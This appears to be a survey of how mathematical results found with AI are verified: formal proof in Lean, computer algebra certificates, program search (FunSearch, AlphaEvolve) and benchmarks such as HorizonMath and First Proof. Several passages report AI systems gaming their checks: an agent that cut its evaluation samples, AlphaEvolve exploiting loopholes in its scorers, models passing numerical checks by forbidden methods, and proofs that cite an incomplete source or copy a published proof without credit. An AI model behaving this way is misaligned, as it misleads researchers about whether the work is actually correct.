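A formal proof can serve as a certificate for the other 52, because the work of checking a proof grows with its length, whatever the form of the statement. A proof assistant can also check a proof that the statement is false. *FrontierMath Erdős* relies on this and accepts a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so any conjecture that can be stated in Lean is eligible.

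Whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols is an NP question, if n counts towards the question's size, because the proof itself is the certificate. Trying every string of up to n symbols will always answer it, but this is far too slow when n is large. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of length 1,000.

In March 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of length n. In the letter, translated as *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956), he asked how the number of steps the best possible machine needs for the hardest formulas grows with n. He claimed that it must grow at least in proportion to n. If it grew only that fast, or even as fast as n², he thought the consequences would be of the greatest importance, because a machine could replace mathematicians'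 work on yes-or-no questions. Mathematicians could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

The letter came to light around 1989, and Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that one can see its question as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer, without any certificate, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size. Gödel also wondered how much one can generally improve on exhaustive search in finite combinatorial problems (quoted in the blog post *godels lost letter*, 2009). Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved Gödel's claim that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to n. This lower bound is far below the number of steps exhaustive search takes, and nobody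 knows where between the two the minimum number of steps lies.

Gödel's machine would find a proof of the given length whenever one exists. A language model only has to find some of these proofs, so it can be useful even if P and NP are different, as most researchers believe.

### Where formal proof runs out

Without a limit on length, the search for a proof may never end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general process can determine whether a given formula is provable in a system of logic he specified. Gödel had already shown that if a consistent set of axioms can be listed by a computer and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms.

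The logical form of a statement also matters. A true existence claim like that of problem 647 always has a proof, consisting of the example and the calculation that checks it, whereas a true claim about all numbers may have none. Turing's halting problem has a similar asymmetry. If a program stops, running it will eventually confirm that, but if it runs forever, there may be no way to find out. Wikipedia's *Undecidable problem* calls a family of problems "partially decidable" if a yes-answer can always be confirmed eventually. Such families resemble NP without its limit on checking time.

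Some short theorems have only extremely long proofs, because no computer can calculate, from the length of any theorem, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, it could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that limit, and Turing showed that no machine can decide this. Stronger axioms can sometimes shorten proofs. Buss, in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, shows by how much, using formulas that encode the claim that they have no short proof in a weaker system. These formulas are artificial, and it is not clear how often the conjectures that interest mathematicians have only very long proofs.

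Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in the 1970s that NP equals co-NP exactly when some proof system gives reasonably short proofs of all logically true statements built from "and", "or" and "not". If the two classes differ, even the shortest formal proof that a graph has no three-colouring will sometimes be far too long to write down, whatever the system.

A proof assistant also needs a precise statement. On the Erdős Problems website, problem 858 is to "estimate" a maximum, and problem 892 is to find a necessary and sufficient condition on a sequence of numbers. The maximum is in a sense an estimate of itself, so whether an answer counts depends on whether mathematicians would find it informative. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 statements written in Lean, in which the solver of such a question must supply both an answer and a proof that it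 is right. Lean can check the proof, but not whether the answer is meaningful.

Even a clear question can be formalized incorrectly. The project has corrected 291 formal statements that did not match the intended mathematics, and nearly half of the errors misrepresented the original statement. Sometimes the original was itself flawed, as with problem 978, about a polynomial's values, where attempts at formalization revealed that Erdős's question needed several more conditions. An audit of a fixed set of 100 problems found at least 14 unfaithful statements. Seven had changed in meaning but were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended, so a correct proof might not settle the real question. Someone therefore has to read the formal statement, though that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

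Other conjectures use concepts that Mathlib, Lean's shared library, does not yet define. The DeepMind project includes 251 files of extra definitions and lemmas to fill such gaps. This limit, at least, should ease as the library grows.

### Counting the Erdős problems

Bloom and Tao maintain a public database with a status label for each Erdős problem. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, gives the counts for 17 October 2026, when the database held 1,221 problems, of which 645 were unresolved:

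| Label | What it means | Problems | Share of unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No finite computation would settle the problem | 593 | 91.9% |
| Falsifiable | A finite counterexample would refute the claim | 25 | 3.9% |
| Verifiable | A finite example would prove the claim | 7 | 1.1% |
| Decidable | Only a finite check remains | 8 | 1.2% |
| Not provable, not disprovable or independent | The standard axioms of set theory cannot give at least one of the two answers | 12 | 1.9% |

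A finite check could settle 40 of the 645 problems, or about 6%. Most of the 40 are falsifiable, so a finite check could settle them only if the claim is false.

The labels are rough. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, an online discussion started by Huschenbeth (2026) about which Erdös problems count as open, Bloom wrote that the status is only a summary and "sometimes somewhat arbitrary". For example, when someone has proved a claim for all large numbers and a finite computation remains, whether the problem counts as solved is partly a matter of taste. Huschenbeth suggested that the computation that would decide problem 580 is "galactic", so a problem labelled "decidable" may not have a practical check.

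The labels probably also miss some problems. The 16 conjectures from *FrontierMath Erdős* that could be settled by a finite object belong to 14 of the database's problems. If the labels were complete, 14 of the 32 problems labelled verifiable or falsifiable would be in Bloom's selection, which covers about a tenth of the unresolved problems. Famous problems may be unusually concrete, but it seems at least as likely that the labels miss some. Even in his selection, nearly four in five problems have no finite check.

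The date matters too. *FrontierMath Erdős* lists 17 of its 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Willems shows only one problem newly marked as resolved between 9 September and 17 October, so the database was probably behind. It can also miss older published solutions. Sawhney and Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

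Formal proof reaches much further. Of the 576 problems that the database marks as resolved, 313, or 54%, already have a solution in Lean.

According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians convey most new results through proofs in ordinary language, which are difficult to verify. Most results that a program can check consist of a precisely specified object that brute force could not find. Often a program can check only one side of a question. For this reason, Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems in its FrontierMath collection have no solution that its checkers could accept, even though it left out problems that mathematicians agree have no solution.

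The organisation included more problems by also accepting strong numerical evidence. For example, factoring certain large numbers within a short time limit is believed to require a general breakthrough, so an AI system that did it would almost certainly have found something interesting. Such evidence is a useful compromise for claims about all cases, although a few fast factorizations do not prove that the method always works.

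All these lists over-represent a few fields. The Erdős problems are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes as more accessible to language models than other areas. In *Formal Conjectures*, 62% of the statements are in number theory and 31% in combinatorics, with some overlap, while about 2% are in algebraic geometry. The paper attributes this skew to the prominence of famous conjectures and Erdős problems, and also notes that Mathlib's coverage limits what contributors can state.

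Number theory and combinatorics deal with many finite objects, such as graphs, colourings and sets of whole numbers. Areas that mainly study infinite spaces or abstract structures probably offer fewer, and if so, 6% overstates the share of all mathematics that is finitely checkable. Epoch AI's collection also leans towards number theory and combinatorics, and the organisation acknowledges that AI may be especially well suited to problems that a program can check.

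## What a language model, computer algebra and literature search each contribute

Few research questions ask for a single object that can be checked, so mathematicians who use AI usually break a question into pieces. They can check many of the pieces even when they cannot check the whole. A language model proposes candidates and writes programs, exact computation tests the candidates, and a literature search finds known methods and sometimes a finished answer.

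### The working loop

In *Large Language Models in Math* (2025), the mathematician Aaron Pixton writes that models are far more useful where a person can easily verify their output. He found them helpful for writing code, finding papers and drawing diagrams. He can test the code on small examples he has worked out by hand, and he can see at once whether a diagram is right. As of August 2025, he did not find models helpful for proofs. An error could be on any line of a model's proof, whereas a human proof usually has only a few points where one is likely. One model's proof that he saw treated odd and even n separately, and in the even case assumed that n/2 is odd, which is false when n is a multiple of 4.

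Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, turn a similar principle into standing instructions for coding agents, which are language models that can write files, run programs and react to the results. For a mathematical question, the instructions amount to roughly this:

1. Search for earlier work, to avoid rediscovering it.
2. Look for counterexamples before attempting a proof, by trying random inputs, boundary cases and every small case.
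3. Write out the derivation step by step before writing any code that depends on it.
4. Write a script that tests each claim, for example by comparing a formula with a brute-force count.
5. Label each claim as verified, partially verified or unverified, and record the failures too.

The group wrote each rule in response to a failure it had seen. One rule forbids the agent from changing how its results are evaluated, because an agent had once cut the number of evaluation samples to save time, which happened to make its results look better. An agent that can edit its own checker can accidentally raise the false-positive rate.

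In one case study, the agent proved a theorem about which choices an optimization program can rule out early. It then ran 2,387 symbolic checks and 487 numerical ones, going through every possible solution of some small problems. These exposed an inverted bound in the derivation that would have made the program rule out too many choices. The checks caught this error before anyone built on the theorem, but they did not prove the corrected version.

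Another case study used all three tools to study how many operating states a power network can have if it has seven nodes and every two are connected. The agent rebuilt a published method for counting the states, compared its counts with the published ones, and then used the method to search for extreme cases. Sampling 1.4 million networks at random had found at most 120 states, but the directed search found a network with 192. Nobody knows whether 192 is the maximum.

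Carbone's *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI* (2025) describes how a model writes a short program, usually in Python, that uses an established library such as SymPy to do the algebra. The library is reliable, so errors come from the model's code. The code may call a function that does not exist, which stops the program with an error message. It may also misstate the problem or omit a boundary case, and then the library correctly computes the wrong thing. If the same model writes both the answer and the check, both may contain the same mistake, which is a good reason to keep some examples worked by hand, as Pixton does.

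### An antiderivative

An antiderivative of a function is another function whose derivative is the first. Differentiating follows a few fixed rules, but going backwards is much harder. Take

x / √(x⁴ + 10x² − 96x − 71)

Nothing about this function suggests that it has an antiderivative with an ordinary formula, but it does. Write Q for the polynomial under the square root, and let

P = x⁶ + 15x⁴ − 80x³ + 27x² − 528x + 781

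R = x⁸ + 20x⁶ − 128x⁵ + 54x⁴ − 1408x³ + 3124x² + 10001

Then ⅛ ln(R + P√Q) is an antiderivative wherever Q is positive. A computer algebra system can check this without any idea of where the formula came from:

1. Differentiate R. The result is 8xP.
2. Expand R² − P²Q. Every power of x cancels, leaving the constant 143,327,232.
3. Because that difference is constant, the derivative of ln(R + P√Q) simplifies to R′/(P√Q). By step 1 this is 8x/√Q, and an eighth of it is the original function.

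Cook makes the same point about differential equations. One can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation, however it was found.

If the 71 becomes 72, no antiderivative has a formula built from powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. Proving this takes a general argument, because testing candidate formulas one at a time can't rule them all out. One such argument is behind the Risch algorithm, a 1968 procedure for deciding whether such a formula exists. Computer algebra systems implement part of this algorithm.

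Simplifying can also fail. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always determine whether a formula equals zero everywhere if the formula may contain constants and functions such as π, sine, exponentials and absolute values. A computer algebra system may therefore be unable to confirm a correct antiderivative, in which case the language model can propose it in another form.

### What computer algebra can certify

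Checking the antiderivative required confirming a polynomial identity, which a computer does by expanding both sides and comparing coefficients. The determinant in the Jacobian counterexample can be checked the same way.

Identities can also show that equations have no solution. The equations x = 0 and xy = 1 have no common solution, because

y · x − 1 · (xy − 1) = 1

and if both equations held, the left side would be 0. The multipliers here are y and −1. More generally, a polynomial belongs to the *ideal* generated by some given polynomials if it is a sum of multiples of them, and the multipliers are a certificate of this. Finding them can take an enormous computation, whereas checking them takes only multiplication and addition. David Hilbert proved that whenever polynomial equations have no common solution, even among the complex numbers, some multipliers produce 1. So this kind of claim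 about absence always has a certificate, although it may be too long to write down.

Certificates exist for many sums as well. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding these numbers over all k gives 2ⁿ. To prove it, define

F(n, k) = C(n, k)/2ⁿ and G(n, k) = −C(n, k − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹

and check that F(n + 1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k + 1) − G(n, k). Adding this equation over all k makes the right side cancel to zero, so the total of F is the same for n + 1 as for n. For n = 0 the total is 1, so it is always 1. Herbert Wilf and Doron Zeilberger showed around 1990 that a large class of identities has certificates like G. These are the hypergeometric identities, in which the ratio of each term to the one before is a quotient of polynomials. Computer algebra systems can often find the certificate as well as check it.

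Some claims that a value is the best possible also have short certificates. Cook mentions linear programming as an example, where the constraints and the goal are linear. Suppose 2x + y is at most 4, x + 2y is at most 5, and the aim is to make x + y as large as possible. Adding the two constraints and dividing by three shows that x + y is at most 3, and x = 1, y = 2 meets both constraints and reaches 3.

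### What computation only suggests

The integral of sin(x)/x from zero to infinity is π/2. It remains exactly π/2 if we multiply the function by sin(x/3)/(x/3), then by the corresponding factors for 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 in turn. Multiplying by the factor for 15 as well makes the integral fall short of π/2 by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Someone checking to ten decimal places would miss this difference and think the pattern held in all eight cases.

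Checking a few cases can sometimes prove a formula. For example, the sum of the first n cubes equals (n(n + 1)/2)². Both sides are polynomials in n of degree 4, and two such polynomials that agree at five values of n must be the same. So checking five values is enough, once someone has shown that the sum is a polynomial of that degree.

Without a proof, numerical agreement is only evidence. Zimmer and colleagues' agent studied Frank–Wolfe, a standard optimization method, on regions whose shape depends on a number p. It estimated the key constants numerically, derived exact formulas for them, and then proved a limit on how fast the method converges in the worst case when p is at least 3. For p between 2 and 3, the numerical evidence supports the same limit, but the proof fails, and Zimmer and colleagues list that case as open.

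### Knuth's cycles

Donald Knuth had been working for several weeks on a problem for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. The problem concerns m³ points, each labelled by three numbers i, j and k from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, and each leads to the point where a different number is larger by 1, with m − 1 going back to 0. Knuth wanted a rule that, for every m above 2, divides all the arrows into three Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point exactly once. He had a solution for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16.

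Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in Knuth's wording and told it to write up each exploration before starting the next. Knuth (2026) reports in *Claude's Cycles* that simple formulas did not work and that a brute-force search was too slow even for m = 3. Random search found solutions for individual sizes but no pattern, and after 25 explorations Claude concluded in its notes that this approach could not give a general construction. Five explorations later, Claude returned to one of the random-search solutions, in which the direction at each point depended only on one coordinate and the remainder of i + j + k after division by m. In the 31st exploration, about an hour after the session began, Claude turned this pattern into a general program.

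For a given size, a program can follow the three trips and confirm that they cover everything. Claude's program passed this test for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and Stappers then tested every odd m up to 101, a size with more than a million points. These tests were strong evidence that the program works for every odd m, but they included only fifty sizes.

Knuth supplied the proof for all odd m. On the first trip, the coordinate i changes so rarely that the path visits all m² points with one value of i before moving on to the next. While i is 0, the coordinate k goes up by 2 each time i + j + k returns to a multiple of m. Steps of 2 around a circle of m values reach every value if m is odd, but only half of them if m is even, so for odd m the path misses no points. Similar arguments settle the other two trips. Kim Morrison, of the Lean community, had formalized the proof by 4 March, within days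 of Knuth's first version.

Knuth also examined how reliable small cases are here. There are 11,502 round trips for m = 3, and a natural rule extends each one to larger odd m. The extended version is valid at m = 5 for 1,012 of them, but 16 of those fail at m = 7. The remaining 996 work for every odd m, so testing m = 5 and m = 7 is enough for this family, though the tests alone could not have shown that. Knuth deduced that exactly 760 solutions of the same general type as Claude's work for all odd m, so there were hundreds of solutions Claude could have found.

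The even sizes were harder. Claude found solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but no general rule, and eventually could no longer write and run its programs correctly. Ho Boon Suan, another of Knuth's friends, then used GPT-5.3-Codex to find a rule for even m from 8 upwards, and tested it on sizes as large as m = 2,000, which has 8 billion points. The rule looked too chaotic to prove by hand. GPT-5.4 Pro proved it in a 14-page paper, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), which Ho did not have to edit. The proof shows that the rule behaves unusually at only two of the m possible remainders of i + j + k when divided by m, and that the moves at these two remainders join many short loops into the three full trips.

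### What literature search adds

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a search engine that finds theorems by meaning among 8.51 million statements from journals and textbooks. The search engine is part of Rethlas, a system Liu helped develop, in which one agent writes a proof and another reviews it in repeated rounds. Rethlas turns the search off in every other round to balance the use of known methods with independent thinking.

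The results need checking, and some errors are easier to catch than others. Models invent references, so Zimmer and colleagues require their agent to confirm the title, authors and year of every source. Pixton warns that summaries of real papers often get details wrong, so one has to read the papers. One of Rethlas's proofs had a subtler error. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and the system's rules required a full quotation of anything it cited. To avoid copying from the book, the agent cited a survey that states only part of the theorem and omits the part the proof needed. Both the survey and the theorem exist, so only someone who compared the survey's statement with its use in the proof could notice the gap.

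In one of Zimmer and colleagues' machine-learning projects, the agent found several independent papers that had explored much the same idea, and the researchers still say they cannot guarantee that the agent's version is new. Knuth had missed a related paper, which came to light only when someone else finished the problem with the help of GPT and Claude. A search that finds an answer can also cause confusion. In October 2025, people announced solutions to some Erdős problems as new, although a model had found them in the literature.

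### What newer models have changed

Pixton's other complaint about proofs in August 2025 was that models used only standard techniques, in uncreative ways. In December 2025, Carbone still described language models as pattern-matchers that cannot verify results on their own. But she uses them with computer algebra and Lean in several projects, and reports that suggestions she had first overlooked or dismissed as implausible led to unexpected progress once verified. The proof for even m came less than three months later. Tao told a conference that same month that AI now "saves more time than it wastes" in mathematics and theoretical physics, according to Nicholson (2026), in *Terence Tao*, an article on OpenAI's own forum. He can also try "crazier things", because he can quickly test whether an idea fails at once.

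The systems built around the models have changed as well. Liu compares Danus, a system from July 2026, with its successor Pharos, from September. Danus split a problem into small steps that took its GPT-5.5 agents about ten minutes each, and did not allow large numerical computations. Pharos runs on GPT-6 Astra, gives its agents harder steps with one to two hours for each, and lets them run numerical experiments within a budget. It no longer consults a second, stronger model, but it still has a separate referee that is given a proof without the reasoning that led to it.

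In one test, Pharos found a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry in just under 20 hours without human help. Three mathematicians had failed to get a proof from GPT-6 Astra Pro alone, even with many rounds of guidance. The final proof uses four of the 273 intermediate results that the referee accepted. Liu selected the examples and works with the teams that build these systems, so the examples are better evidence of what the systems can do than of how often they succeed.

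These referees are themselves language models reading ordinary mathematical prose, so they can accept wrong proofs and reject correct ones. OSVerify, a more careful referee that Liu also worked on, has one agent propose possible errors and another judge whether they are real. In a test on research-level problems with a deliberately weak model, it rejected 58% of wrong solutions while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. A majority vote of 16 ordinary judgements rejected 36% of wrong solutions. With stronger models, OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven papers released by OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found an error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve earlier rounds of checking with Claude and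 GPT models had found nothing wrong.

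## Benchmarks and trials with automatic checkers

Besides confirming a finished answer, an exact checker can steer a search by scoring thousands of candidates. It can also grade AI systems on problems that nobody has solved, because it needs no answer key. Google DeepMind has used checkers to steer searches since 2023, and benchmarks that use them to grade AI systems on unsolved problems followed in 2026.

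### Searching for programs

Google DeepMind used FunSearch to look for large *cap sets*, among other problems. In the case described here, a cap set is a collection of eight-digit strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that contains no line. Three different strings form a line if, at each of the eight positions, their digits are all the same or all different. Any two strings determine the third string on their line, so a computer can check a collection of 512 strings by confirming, for each of its 130,816 pairs, that the third string is not in the collection. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings, where the previous record was 496.

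The method is a loop:

1. A person writes a scorer and a simple program that produces a valid but poor answer.
2. The system shows a language model some of the best programs so far, and the model writes a new variant.
3. The system runs the variant, scores what it produces and discards anything invalid.
4. Good variants join the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

For cap sets, the language model rewrote only one short function, which ranked the strings. The rest of the program went down the ranking and added each string that did not complete a line. Every result was therefore a valid cap set, and its size depended on the ranking.

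AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, follows the same loop with stronger language models. It can rewrite a whole file of hundreds of lines of code, whereas FunSearch rewrote a function of up to 20 lines. Its scorers can run for hours, and it needs thousands of language model samples instead of millions.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph on 50 points to explain why it can help to search for programs that generate objects instead of searching for the objects directly. The aim is to draw as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. A conventional search would add and remove lines one at a time. But the best answer, the Hoffman–Singleton graph with 175 lines, is very regular, and regular objects often have short programs. A search among programs is much more likely to find such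 objects, just as the guess about symmetry made the 17-point colouring easy to find.

However, a call to a language model takes far more computation than changing one line in a graph. When scoring is quick, a conventional search can try many more candidates. For most problems, the group therefore had AlphaEvolve write programs that search. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. A single call to the language model can then lead to millions of quick trials.

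### The trial on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, who include Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. The group also reports the problems where it fell short. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average, and the group thinks traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. They chose problems that suit the system, with a numerical score that a search can raise step by step, so the results are weak evidence of how AlphaEvolve would do on mathematics in general.

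The group also measured the cost of a search. On one fairly simple problem, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one to reach the same quality. But the expensive model cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token, so the search with the cheap model cost far less, a few dollars in total. In the formula (generation + checking)/p, using the cheap model reduced the cost of an attempt much more than it reduced p. On a harder problem, about Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing the two models sometimes worked better than using the expensive one alone, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions added variety.

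In some runs, AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the scorer instead of finding better objects. A typical weak point is a condition that must hold everywhere but that the scorer tests only at sample points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the scorer tests only x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) − 0.5 passes because it equals 0.5 at every one of these points, but it drops to −1.5 halfway between them. A search that keeps whatever scores highest will tend to find such loopholes, even if nobody intends it to.

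Scores on particular sizes also don't prove that a construction works in general. The aim of the finite field Kakeya problem is to find a small set of points, in a finite version of space, that contains a whole line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction that seemed to work in general. Deep Think, a Google model built for long reasoning, then proved the construction correct and derived a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. Two other constructions, one for Nikodym sets, led Tao to write papers.

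### HorizonMath

HorizonMath is a set of 113 problems that Wang and colleagues assembled to measure this kind of discovery. It covers eight areas: number theory, combinatorics, discrete geometry, coding theory, special functions, spectral theory, statistical mechanics and continuum physics. AI agents with web access compiled a long list of candidates from the research literature, and human experts cut it down. Ten have known solutions and serve as a calibration set, while the other 103 were unsolved. An answer is a short Python function that returns a formula or another explicit object rather than a proof.

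There are three ways of checking an answer:

- **Closed forms.** Most of the problems concern a number that a computer can calculate but for which nobody knows an exact formula. The checker compares the proposed formula with a reference value to 20 digits, or to as many digits as are reliably known if that is fewer.
- **Improved bounds.** The answer must beat a published record. In one problem, the answer is a table of seven rows of six whole numbers, each rising from 0, in which all 105 differences between numbers in the same row are distinct. The best published table has a largest entry of 112, so an answer passes if its largest entry is 111 or less.
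- **New constructions.** The answer must have a list of required properties. For example, nobody knows whether there are three 10 × 10 Latin squares (grids with each of ten symbols once in every row and column) such that laying any two over each other produces all 100 ordered pairs of symbols. A program can check a proposed trio at once.

One of the closed-form problems comes from a calculation in physics:

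I₀ = (4√2/π) ∫₀¹ (1 + √z)/(1 + z)³ × (2E(z) − (1 − z)K(z)) dz

K and E are the complete elliptic integrals, standard functions that also give the period of a pendulum and the perimeter of an ellipse. Numerical integration gives I₀ ≈ 1.77425, but the paper in which the integral appeared had no formula for it. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

I₀ = Γ(¼)²/(8√π) + Γ(¾)²/√π

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The check has three steps:

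1. A language model reads the submitted code and looks for forbidden operations.
2. A program evaluates the formula to high precision.
3. The program compares the result with the numerical value of the integral and accepts the formula if the first 20 digits agree.

Here the two agree to 140 digits. Wang and colleagues also derive the formula by showing that the integral equals 2E(½) − ½K(½).

The first step matters because a useless answer can easily pass if the only test is numerical. Anyone could write the first 25 digits of I₀ as a fraction, which would match the reference value but explain nothing about the integral. The rules therefore allow only finite formulas built from fractions, algebraic numbers, constants such as π and e, and standard functions. They forbid integrals, infinite series, numerical equation-solving and approximations presented as exact values. The group also left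 out problems that a standard algorithm can solve, and the prompts give only the first few digits of each number.

Wang and colleagues tested nine models:

| Model | Calibration problems solved, of 10 | Unsolved problems solved, of 103 | Right digits, forbidden method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
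| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 0 | not given |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The best total is 13 of 113, or 11.5%, and every other model scored below 10%. Without the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex would have scored 60 instead of 10. The judge that enforces the rules is a language model, so it may miss a loophole or reject an unusual but legitimate answer.

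Each model had one attempt at each problem, except that GPT-5.4 Pro got a second attempt at problems where its first succeeded. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what thousands of attempts would find. The table also predates the GPT-6 models.

GPT-5.4 Pro found three of the six new results, and GPT-5.6 Sol Max found all six. Domain experts confirmed them. One is the integral. Another is an arrangement of 128 thin triangles, each with its own fixed slope, that are meant to overlap as much as possible. It covers an area of about 0.1091, down from AlphaEvolve's record of 0.1148. GPT-5.4 Pro found it by writing a search program, much as AlphaEvolve does. A third result lowers the constant c in an upper bound on the Ramsey numbers R(k,k), which grow no faster than roughly cᵏ. Mathematicians had already supplied a general argument with adjustable parts, and the model only had to find better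 settings for them.

The remaining three are closed forms, one for a quantity connected with the Airy function and two for electromagnetic waves around a sphere. Wang and colleagues treat any formula that passes the numerical test as a strong conjecture until someone proves it. A 20-digit test would catch the sin(x)/x integral that falls just short of π/2, but some similar integrals differ from the expected value only at much later digits.

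### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Wang and colleagues chose problems partly because they were easy to collect, and rated the difficulty themselves. Epoch AI asked mathematicians to propose problems for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Each problem must interest mathematicians in its own right and have resisted serious attempts to solve it. An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, then judges how important a solution would be. The pilot version, from early 2026, had 14 problems, and the full version followed in July.

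| Grade | What a solution would mean | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | The question is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it | Graphs that prove a lower bound on a family of Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy with it as a typical piece of work | Certain algebraic surfaces with as many singular points as one likes |
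| Major advance | Most people in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | A polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular rare symmetry |
| Breakthrough | Most mathematicians would want to know about it | An algorithm that tells whether passing a knot's string through itself once can untie it |

The contributors guess that between two and 100 mathematicians have seriously tried each pilot problem, and that the best-placed expert would need between a week and ten years of full-time work for an even chance of solving it. Mathematicians warned that the time estimates may be no better than noise.

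Each problem has its own checker. The program for the polynomial problem tests whether the roots have the required symmetry. When a problem asks for a construction for every size, Epoch AI requires an algorithm and runs it on sizes that have no known construction and are too large for a blind search. Passing this test is strong evidence, though not proof, that the algorithm works in general. Epoch AI decided against using Lean because many fields lack the necessary definitions in Lean, because it wanted to separate mathematical skill from skill at formalization, and because Lean may contain obscure bugs that an AI could exploit.

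In the pilot, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could usually solve easier variants with known answers. On the real problems, they either tried routine optimization or identified the problem as open and stopped. Epoch AI now gives each new leading model four attempts per problem, with web search, the ability to run programs and up to a million tokens of output per attempt. When a checker accepts an answer, a mathematician has to confirm it before Epoch AI counts the problem as solved and retires it. Wang and colleagues report that some of the original 14 problems had already been solved and removed. Because the set keeps changing, Epoch AI publishes no percentage scores for individual systems.

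The organisation listed in advance some reasons to discount a success. An answer might pass the checker without offering the insight the contributor had hoped for, an overlooked paper might already contain most of the solution, or a company might use a month of supercomputer time on a search.

Epoch AI hopes that the collection will provide a "denominator" for reports of AI successes. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture showed that AI can make a major contribution to mathematics, but not how often it can do so on problems of similar importance. A fixed list of problems is a better basis for estimating that rate than a collection of announcements, but the number of solvable problems on the list is uncertain. Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% have no answer that its checkers could accept.

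### First Proof

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI on research questions they have answered, before they publish the answers. The AI's answers are proofs in ordinary language, so experts have to grade them.

The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. The organisers released ten questions and published their own proofs about a week later. They did not grade the submissions or check how much human help participants had used. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, estimated that AI had solved six to eight of the ten (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions, and its chief scientist thought six of the proofs were very likely correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of those six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges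 that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

The organisers ran the second batch themselves. Nature described it as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Every question had a known proof of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Before choosing the ten questions, the organisers tested several leading models on the candidates for up to 30 minutes each, and none solved any of the ten they kept.

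Four systems then had 24 hours to answer all ten questions without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt per question. The other three were *harnesses* from university teams, programs that call a language model many times and check its work. The four systems produced 39 solutions. Thirty referees graded them without knowing which system had written each one, and at least two referees read each solution. The grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. An error counted as minor only if the referee trusted a specialist to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

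Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, meaning flawless or minor revisions. Two others received major revisions at best, and no system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, points out that seven is the combined total for all four systems. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

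The referees also found things that a pass-or-fail grade would not show. One system impressed them by solving a problem about random equations with a different method from the human one. Three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting a published proof, and two of them copied even its labels without citing it. Solutions often handled the routine steps in meticulous detail and skipped over the hardest ones. In a probability problem, one proof relied on a lemma that did not seem to appear in the papers cited for it, and the referees constructed a counterexample to the lemma.

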